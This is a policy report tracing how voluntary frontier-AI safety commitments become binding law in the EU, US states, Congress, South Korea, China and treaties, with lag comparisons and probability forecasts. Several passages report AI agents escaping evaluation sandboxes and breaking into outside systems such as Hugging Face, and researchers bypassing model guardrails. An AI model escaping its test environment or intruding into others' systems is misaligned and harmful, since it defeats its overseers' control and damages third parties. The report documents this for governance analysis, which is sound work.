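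Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

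The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the statutory deadline and about three weeks before the duties applied. Signatories write a safety and security framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before release. The framework closely resembles the one companies promised in Seoul, but a regulator now reads it.

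The code is an accepted means of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act, much as a medical device maker must if it does not follow IEC 62304. The approach of a fixed date gave companies a reason to settle on a code quickly, which they would not have had if the code had come before the Act.

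The Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The first formal cases may be close. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because AI agents had escaped the companies' test environments and broken into other systems. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which an OpenAI agent escaped during an evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including the software platform Hugging Face. The Act exempts research and testing before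 a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes, which would mean the EU's requirements begin only after the stage at which these accidents happened.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has delayed other parts of the AI Act. Developers were supposed to check "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control, against harmonised standards. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed postponing the high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus package, and Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on the new dates in May 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August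 2027 to August 2028.

The Omnibus did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties could take effect without a harmonised standard because the Act allows the code of practice to stand in for one.

Until the standards exist, developers of high-risk systems have to work out for themselves what "accurate" or "adequately supervised" means. Just Security argues that their internal documents then determine what the law means in practice, because courts and regulators have nothing else to refer to. Canada's AI bill, introduced in 2022, failed in 2025 partly because of the same problem. It left the content of its main duties to later regulations, and critics objected that they could not judge rules the government had not yet written.

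### What California and New York kept

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), it would have required developers to assess their models and adopt reasonable safeguards, with third-party audits, before release. It would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, although he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

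A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which dropped the ban and the agency. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

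SB 53 takes its framework requirement almost directly from the Seoul pledge, but a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it now breaks the law. The company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can loosen them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. When SB 53 took effect, the first company framework was 2.3 years old and the Seoul pledge was 1.6 years old.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and replace much of the text with language close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. According to Fryc, developers must also disclose how they deal with outside standards,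 as in California. Illinois has a third frontier law, SB 315.

In both California and New York, legislators voted to require companies to hold back dangerous models, but each governor accepted only duties to disclose and report. Companies had already promised much of that disclosure.

### Washington's testing agreements

The federal government briefly had a binding rule. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The department began requiring these reports in January 2024. Like NHTSA's order on crash reports, the requirement was binding but easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished a regulation on the reports.

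CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the Trump administration's early policy through three documents published between July 2025 and March 2026, which aimed to win the AI race with China and remove regulatory obstacles. Testing later returned on a voluntary basis. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

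On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, having pulled an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* recounts. The order works in steps:

1. Agencies build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set the score at which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
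2. A developer may ask the government whether its model passes that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not release it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

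After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise. At the end of September 2026 they signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

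The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its first board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Even so, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas they could not check most of the 2023 promises.

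*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two earlier cases that bear on whether such a scheme could become binding without Congress. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. By 2016 government auditors were using its categories, and in 2017 an executive order required federal agencies to follow it or risk problems with their budgets. Contractors then adopted it, and several states gave some legal protection to companies that did the same. The government had no similar leverage to enforce the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, because it does not fund the computer systems of companies like Facebook. Industry called the 2015 draft statute excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress introduced it.

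Liu concludes that the government, as a large customer for AI, could use procurement in the same way. The argument is reasonable, but the cybersecurity framework remains voluntary for most private companies more than twelve years later. A procurement rule would bind only developers that wanted the contract, and the next president could cancel the rule.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has argued for two years about whether a federal law should override state laws, known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Later that year Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill under which the Department of Energy would run compulsory tests of frontier AI before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill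 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, on penalty of up to $1 million a day, and bar states from regulating the development of models for three years. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group campaigning for AI regulation, complained that the draft would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into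 a national maximum. DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions separately as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill borrows California's requirement that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it would give developers a year from enactment to do so. An independent auditor would check compliance every year.

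The bill goes further for companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would have to retain a private, government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and by a final order for 90. Renewal would require a new finding, and the company could challenge a suspension in court. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. LegiScan's *US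 HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach, a "duty of care" that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block a release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no text.

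Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Other senators' proposals included a compulsory kill switch from John Kennedy and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

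The bills have since become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that had been proposed by 4 December. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal (2026) | Who checks the model | Power to stop a model | Overrides state frontier laws | Stage |
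|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Yes | In committee |
| Senate draft, September | In dispute | Block a release, subject to court challenge | Yes | Talks stalled |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Private verifiers | Yes | No | No formal Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | No | One Democratic senator |
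| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release; limit the pace of development | No | Discussion draft from both parties |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

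After the November elections, Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Every bill in the table will lapse when the present Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump still opposed federal legislation in late September, as Duball reported, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The Democratic majorities will be able to hold hearings and pass bills more easily, but to make law they will need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

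### South Korea, China and the treaties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, but the government has suspended fines for at least a year. China issued rules on generative AI in July 2023, before the White House commitments, and they took effect on 15 August. The rules deal mainly with content, including political content, and require a security assessment and registration before a company offers certain services to the public. For catastrophic risks, China relies more on voluntary texts, such as the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

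The only treaty specifically on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. It binds governments and lets each one decide how to deal with private companies. It contains no technical requirements for frontier models, so even in force it would not oblige a developer to test anything.

The United Nations has focused on advice and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose reports are not supposed to prescribe policy, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The following month more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI systems by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away.

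Some of the strongest requests for international limits have come from inside the industry. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government in a July 2026 statement to support an international effort on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

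One proposal was to measure capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The proposal would become a voluntary code only if companies agreed on a measure and a number, so a binding version is at least two steps away.

### Publish, test, obtain approval, stop

These duties are at very different stages, so a single date for "AI regulation" would mislead. The lags below start at the first promise of each kind.

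| Duty | First promise | First binding rule in force | Lag in years | US federal stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 19 September 2023 | California, 1 January 2026 | 2.3 | Bills |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | 21 July 2023 | EU, 2 August 2025 | 2.0 | Voluntary agreements; bills |
| Obtain approval before release | None | China, 15 August 2023, for some public services | None | Bills |
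| Stop or withdraw a dangerous model | 19 September 2023 | EU, 2 August 2026, by order of the Commission | 2.9 | Bills |

A duty to test is weaker if the developer runs the tests and judges the results, as the EU rules mostly allow. Testing by a government evaluator can also be weak. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block the model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The evaluation's effect on developers would depend on CAISI's staff and budget. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the term. The Institute points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not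 settled which incidents must be reported.

No company promised to seek approval, so there is no voluntary code on approval to turn into law. The closest thing in the United States is the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, which developers may skip. But Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, companies are under more pressure to wait for the government's view than the order's text suggests.

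Companies promised to stop, but the promise has proved fragile. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do. A duty to stop has also been the hardest for lawmakers to pass, as SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act showed. The EU's version gives the Commission a power rather than placing a standing duty on developers. It applies to models on the market, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model for internal use may fall outside it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both cover internal use.

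## Is frontier AI like ships, drones, cars and medical software?

The lags in the four fields can help forecast AI rules only if frontier AI resembles those fields in ways that affect how quickly governments act. It closely resembles them in what the rules require of companies, but differs in who would enforce the rules, how many companies they would cover and how fast the technology changes. Some of these differences suggest a shorter lag and others a longer one.

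### What they share

Like a crewless ship or a robotaxi, an AI agent working on a computer takes actions that no person approves one by one. No official can check every action in advance, so lawmakers ask the maker to explain how it keeps the system safe. Carmakers will do this in safety cases under the UN's Regulation 185, and AI developers do it in safety frameworks, which are much looser documents, under California's SB 53.

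The company also knows far more than the official who reads the document. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from that assumption about frontier AI and argues that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules themselves. Drafters at the IMO and the UN vehicle forum took much the same approach to ships and cars.

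These similarities explain why AI laws look like the earlier ones. They explain less about timing, which depends more on the differences.

### Five differences

A ship has a flag state and a car needs approval before sale, but an AI model has no fixed place of use. Johnson and Bowman (2021) argue in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI* that national regulators can handle drones and automated vehicles because borders are clear and agencies already oversee the conventional versions. AI applications cross borders and sectors. That should slow rules on how people use AI, since one text has to cover both hiring software and border control. It should matter less for rules on developers, because a trained model is a single product with one owner. The EU AI Act fits this pattern, since its duties on general-purpose models applied on time and those on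 high-risk uses were delayed. But it is only one law, and a code of practice stood in for missing standards on general-purpose models.

The lack of an established regulator suggests that binding rules for frontier AI will come more slowly, because Congress would first have to give an agency powers over AI developers like those the FDA has over medical devices and NHTSA has over cars. Officials can act quickly where an existing law covers AI. Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data four months after the product's launch, though its concern was privacy, not catastrophic risk. Existing powers can also make later rules unnecessary, as the history of IEC 62304 shows, so the effect of having a regulator is clearest for the first rule.

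Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which should make rules faster to write and easier to enforce. Seven companies made the first White House commitments, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order named more than a hundred. But a small, rich industry can also organise against rules it dislikes. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law article that opposes most technology-specific statutes, relies on the old economic argument that a few firms with a lot to lose will lobby harder than a public whose members would each gain a little. The governors of California and New York accepted disclosure duties but refused bans on releasing dangerous models, which fits the argument without proving it. Having few developers probably speeds up the milder duties but slows the strict ones.

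Rivalry between states slows treaties. The Cartagena Protocol set international rules on trade in genetically modified organisms, but Johnson and Bowman note that the United States, Canada and Australia have not ratified it. Cooperation on safety is also difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, finds that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The effect of rivalry on a country's own rules is less clear. Worries about competitiveness delayed President Trump's 2026 testing order but did not stop it.

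Finally, AI capabilities change within months. This draws lawmakers' attention quickly, and the European Parliament voted for duties on general models less than seven months after ChatGPT appeared. It also makes drafting harder. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) traces the term "foundation models", which Stanford researchers introduced in August 2021, after the Commission had proposed the Act. Parliament used the term in its June 2023 text, but the version leaked in January 2024, before the Act was adopted, had replaced it with "general-purpose AI models".

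### Can law keep up?

Legal scholars call this difficulty the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argue that science and technology have sped up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed.

Dickinson, drawing on the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, describes how rulemaking slows down in American agencies. Each new rule needs economic and other analyses, then review inside and outside the agency, and the agency's lawyers revise the text to withstand possible lawsuits. Officials respond by issuing guidance instead of formal rules. If that is right, the procedures that delay binding rules also produce more voluntary codes.

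The evidence that rulemaking has kept getting slower is weaker. GAO's average times for issuing workplace safety standards rose in the 1990s but fell in the 2000s. The pacing argument does not depend on a steady slowdown, because a median of eight and a half years from code to law is long for a technology whose capabilities change within months. Incorporation by reference can also make old standards binding. The 2016 edition of ISO 13485 was almost ten years old when it became compulsory for American device makers.

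Gary Marchant recommends relying more on voluntary codes. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he reports that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 voluntary AI programmes, about two thirds of which had no public mechanism for ensuring they did what they promised. He still prefers such codes to waiting for legislation, and concludes that they work better when people see them as legitimate and when somebody can enforce them indirectly.

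One reply to the pacing argument is that law can keep up if it is general enough. A rule in the narrow sense, such as a posted speed limit, sets in advance what is allowed, while a standard in the legal sense, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves that to whoever judges the case. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so standards suit a field where the facts keep changing. Dickinson would rely mostly on courts applying the existing law of negligence, product liability and fraud. But courts mostly act after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm is catastrophic.

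Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin with broad binding principles, such as a duty to develop and deploy frontier AI safely. Regulators and outside experts would supervise companies closely, and more detailed rules would follow as knowledge improved. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions about regulators and risks are wrong.

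The four fields give this second reply some support. The FDA's 1996 quality rule required companies to validate software without prescribing how, and it remained in force for almost thirty years. The EU's drone regulation similarly leaves open how to assess risk, and SORA provides a method. But this approach depends on someone supplying the detail in time. Late standards held up the AI Act's high-risk duties and left drone makers little time to prepare for Remote ID. Larsson and colleagues add that codes, delegated acts and later standards all make a law harder to predict, which makes it harder to obey. General duties can therefore become law early and stay current, but much of the pacing problem then moves to standards committees and regulators' staff.

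### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much a race between law and capability matters. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than progress in the models, will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They want institutions reformed rather than frozen or bypassed, and they put more weight on society's ability to withstand failures than on alignment alone.

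*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Ships and cars fit this pattern well. The IMO has been able to spend ten years on rules for autonomous ships partly because so few are sailing.

If this view is right, a lag of eight or nine years is less alarming than it looks for harms that depend on adoption, since a hospital that has not bought a system cannot be hurt by its errors. The argument is weaker for harms that begin inside the developer. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was still being evaluated, and no customer had adopted it. How soon hazards of that kind appear depends on what the systems can do, and slow institutions make them worse.

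### Codes that never became law

Whichever technology frontier AI most resembles, the seventeen cases undercount voluntary codes that never became binding, because most cases were added only after a lawmaker took up the subject.

Nanotechnology is the best-documented omission from this comparison. ISO set up a nanotechnology committee in 2005, and it had published 95 standards by November 2021, according to Johnson and Bowman. Some scholars called for a treaty on the health and environmental risks. Marchant took part in discussions around 2006 in which people insisted that only binding law would be enough, but fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. The EU and New Zealand had passed rules only for particular applications.

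In stem-cell research, by contrast, leading journals require researchers to show that they followed agreed standards, so a scientist who ignores those standards may not be able to publish, whatever the law requires. Outside the life sciences, the Obama administration's privacy principles and NIST's cybersecurity framework are also voluntary standards.

If the sample omits four codes that stayed voluntary for more than fourteen years, including them would raise the Kaplan–Meier median from 8.5 years to 11.3. Including nine such codes would leave no median, because more than half of the codes would still be voluntary at the end of the record. The number of missing codes is unknown because there is no full list of safety codes that governments ignored.

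The bias has less effect on forecasts of further duties similar to those legislatures have already placed on AI developers. It matters most for a new kind of proposal, such as a cap on how far AI may exceed human ability, which may never become law.

### Other technologies to compare with

Writers on AI governance often look for precedents in other fields. Nuclear weapons are the dominant comparison, as Hatz's review shows, and aviation is also common. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, study agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI commitments. These writers mostly want to know which institutions work. How quickly voluntary codes become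 binding is a different question, and the answer varies widely with the reference class chosen.

| Class | Clock starts | Binding rule applies | Lag in years | Compared with the 8.5-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 5 March 1970 | 23.7 | Nearly three times as long |
| Civil aviation: US pilots' licences | Private licences, 1911 | Federal rules, 31 December 1926 | 15.5 | Nearly twice as long |
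| Gene-synthesis screening, US | Industry protocol, November 2009 | Federal funding condition, November 2026 to October 2027 | 17.0 to 17.9 | Twice as long |
| Bank capital, US | Basel Accord, July 1988 | First minimum, 31 December 1990 | 2.5 | Less than a third |

The nuclear figure needs the most care, because the Baruch Plan was an American proposal for international control, not a code that anyone could follow. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons. They doubt that the major powers have reached a similar understanding about AI. This class would lengthen a forecast for a treaty between rivals but has little bearing on a Californian statute.

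In early aviation, a private body, the Aero Club of America, issued licences that no federal law required. Airlines and manufacturers later asked for federal rules because they thought the public would not fly without them. AI companies have won more than a billion users without that reassurance, so the commercial pressure for regulation is weaker.

Gene synthesis is the closest match to frontier AI. A small number of companies make DNA to order, a customer could use it to build a pathogen, and the industry wrote its own screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes bipartisan concern about national security and industry support for making the rules compulsory. Even so, the move to binding rules has taken seventeen years and is incomplete. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally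 funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The government is phasing it in over 340 days.

The policy has large gaps. The biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that suppliers need to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so someone could order shorter pieces from several firms and join them. The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, and NIST has to run much of the system without funding to match. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that only Congress can close the gap for privately funded buyers, and that the text to do so already exists. Under the strict definition of a binding rule, screening is not yet binding for those buyers. For AI, this class suggests that conditions on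 federal money may arrive well before a general statute.

Bank regulation moved fastest because the officials who wrote the Basel Accord already supervised the banks. They agreed on a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, then imposed it in their own countries. No group of AI regulators could do that in 2023. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, so later tightening of the EU's rules might resemble bank regulation more than the first round did.

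### Which AI rules the four fields can help to forecast

The four fields are a fair guide to duties on how a company manages safety. Like the AI laws, the ISM Code, the cybersecurity law for medical devices and NHTSA's crash-reporting order require companies to make plans, keep records or tell the authorities what went wrong. The first AI duties of this kind came two to three years after companies made voluntary promises, sooner than in almost all of the seventeen cases, though the EU had begun drafting its law before those promises. The median may therefore be somewhat too long for further duties of this kind. The fields are also a good guide to AI inside cars and medical devices, because the same regulators will use the same procedures.

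These sectors are a rougher guide to pass-or-fail tests and approval before release. Vehicle and medical device regulators have long experience of both, but mostly with products whose intended use is known. The slow cases seem more relevant here, especially the lack of an American rule on automated driving.

The seventeen rules offer almost no guidance on limiting what an AI developer may build or run internally. None was written to restrict a company's private research, and shipowners and carmakers seldom endanger the public before their product leaves the yard or the factory. The four fields also offer little guidance on a treaty between the United States and China, because IMO and ICAO convert codes into binding rules through procedures that their members accepted decades ago, and no comparable body exists for AI.

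## What dates do the cases imply for frontier AI?

A federal statute putting safety duties on American AI developers will more likely than not apply by the end of 2030. A binding international instrument will probably not exist by 2035.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statute with binding safety duties | 15% | 60% | 80% |
| Legal power to block a model before release | 10% | 40% | 55% |
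| Binding international instrument with technical requirements | Under 1% | 5% | 20% |

The estimates below start from the lags for ships, drones, cars and medical software, adjusted by judgement about the present situation. Each step is separate, so readers can change one they disagree with and keep the rest.

### Four events

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true, so each event needs a definition that a stranger could apply.

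1. A law in a jurisdiction of at least 30 million people obliges frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. This happened on 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect.
2. A US federal statute obliges frontier developers to test, report on, audit or otherwise control the dangers of their models, and at least one of those duties has begun to apply. Laws on deepfakes, children's safety or chip exports do not count.
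3. The US federal government or the EU has a legal power, in force, to stop the first release of a general-purpose model because it is dangerous, whether or not the developer asked for a review.
4. A treaty, or a rule made under one, sets tests, thresholds or limits for frontier models and is in force for at least three countries, including the United States or China.

The third definition needs the most care. It leaves out the EU's power over models already on the market, China's registration of public chatbots, and the voluntary review under President Trump's order of June 2026.

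One measure comes close to meeting this criterion. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026 requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Export licences control who abroad may receive a model, but not its release inside the United States. That difference is small for a company that sells online worldwide, so one could generously say that the event has already happened.

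### A check on the first event

Anthropic published the first company safety framework on 19 September 2023. A forecast from the survival curve that day would have given the first event no chance of happening before 2026, because none of the seventeen codes became binding in less than 2.7 years. The event happened after 2.3 years. Seventeen cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 19, or about 5%.

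That is a miss, though a smaller one than it looks. The first event needed only one large jurisdiction to act, and the fastest of several usually acts sooner than a typical one. If five jurisdictions each had an independent 5% chance of acting, there was a 23% chance that at least one would. The second event depends on Congress alone, which has already taken longer than California, the EU or South Korea did. The check therefore suggests that the method's dates for AI are too late, but gives little idea by how much.

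California's duty could also be undone. State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* describes a federal task force set up to sue states over their AI laws and names California's as a possible early target.

### What the curve gives for the other three

If a code is still voluntary after e years, the chance that it becomes binding by year t is

P(by t, given not yet at e) = 1 − S(t)/S(e)

where S is the share of past codes still voluntary at each age. For the federal statute the clock starts with the White House commitments of 21 July 2023, which were 3.4 years old on 5 December 2026. The matching cases are the eleven national ones. One of them, Remote ID for drones, was binding by that age, so S(e) is 10/11. At the end of 2027 the commitments will be 4.4 years old, and by that age a second case had become binding, so S(t) is 9/11. The formula gives 1 − 9/10, or 10%.

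Ten national codes were still voluntary at the age the White House commitments have now reached. One of the ten became binding within about a year, three by the age the commitments will reach at the end of 2030, and six by the age they will reach in 2035.

| Event | Clock starts | Matching cases | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statute | 21 July 2023 (White House commitments) | 11 national | 10% | 30% | 60% |
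| Power to block | 19 September 2023 (first promise to hold a model back) | 11 national | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| International instrument | 30 October 2023 (G7 code of conduct) | 6 international | 0% | 17% | 75% |

Some of these figures are fragile. On 31 December 2030 the White House commitments will be 2,720 days old. The EU's classes for medical software became binding at 2,725 days and Germany's rules for driverless vehicles at 2,750. Moving the deadline one month later would therefore raise the estimate for the statute from 30% to 50%. The 30% estimate is also based on three cases out of ten, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

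### Adjusting for what has happened since

The next table shows changes to the first two rows, in percentage points. Each cell lists the changes for the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035, in that order. The sizes are judgements, rounded to the nearest five points because nothing supports greater precision.

| Reason | US federal statute | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 10 / 30 / 60 | 10 / 20 / 60 |
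| Several past lags fall just after the end-of-2030 mark | 0 / +10 / 0 | 0 / +15 / 0 |
| Bills with full text | +5 / +10 / +5 | +5 / +5 / +5 |
| Election results | +5 / +5 / +5 | +5 / +5 / 0 |
| Incidents | +5 / +5 / +5 | +5 / +5 / +5 |
| Companies asking for rules | +5 / +5 / +5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| President opposed, in office until January 2029 | −10 / −5 / 0 | −10 / −5 / 0 |
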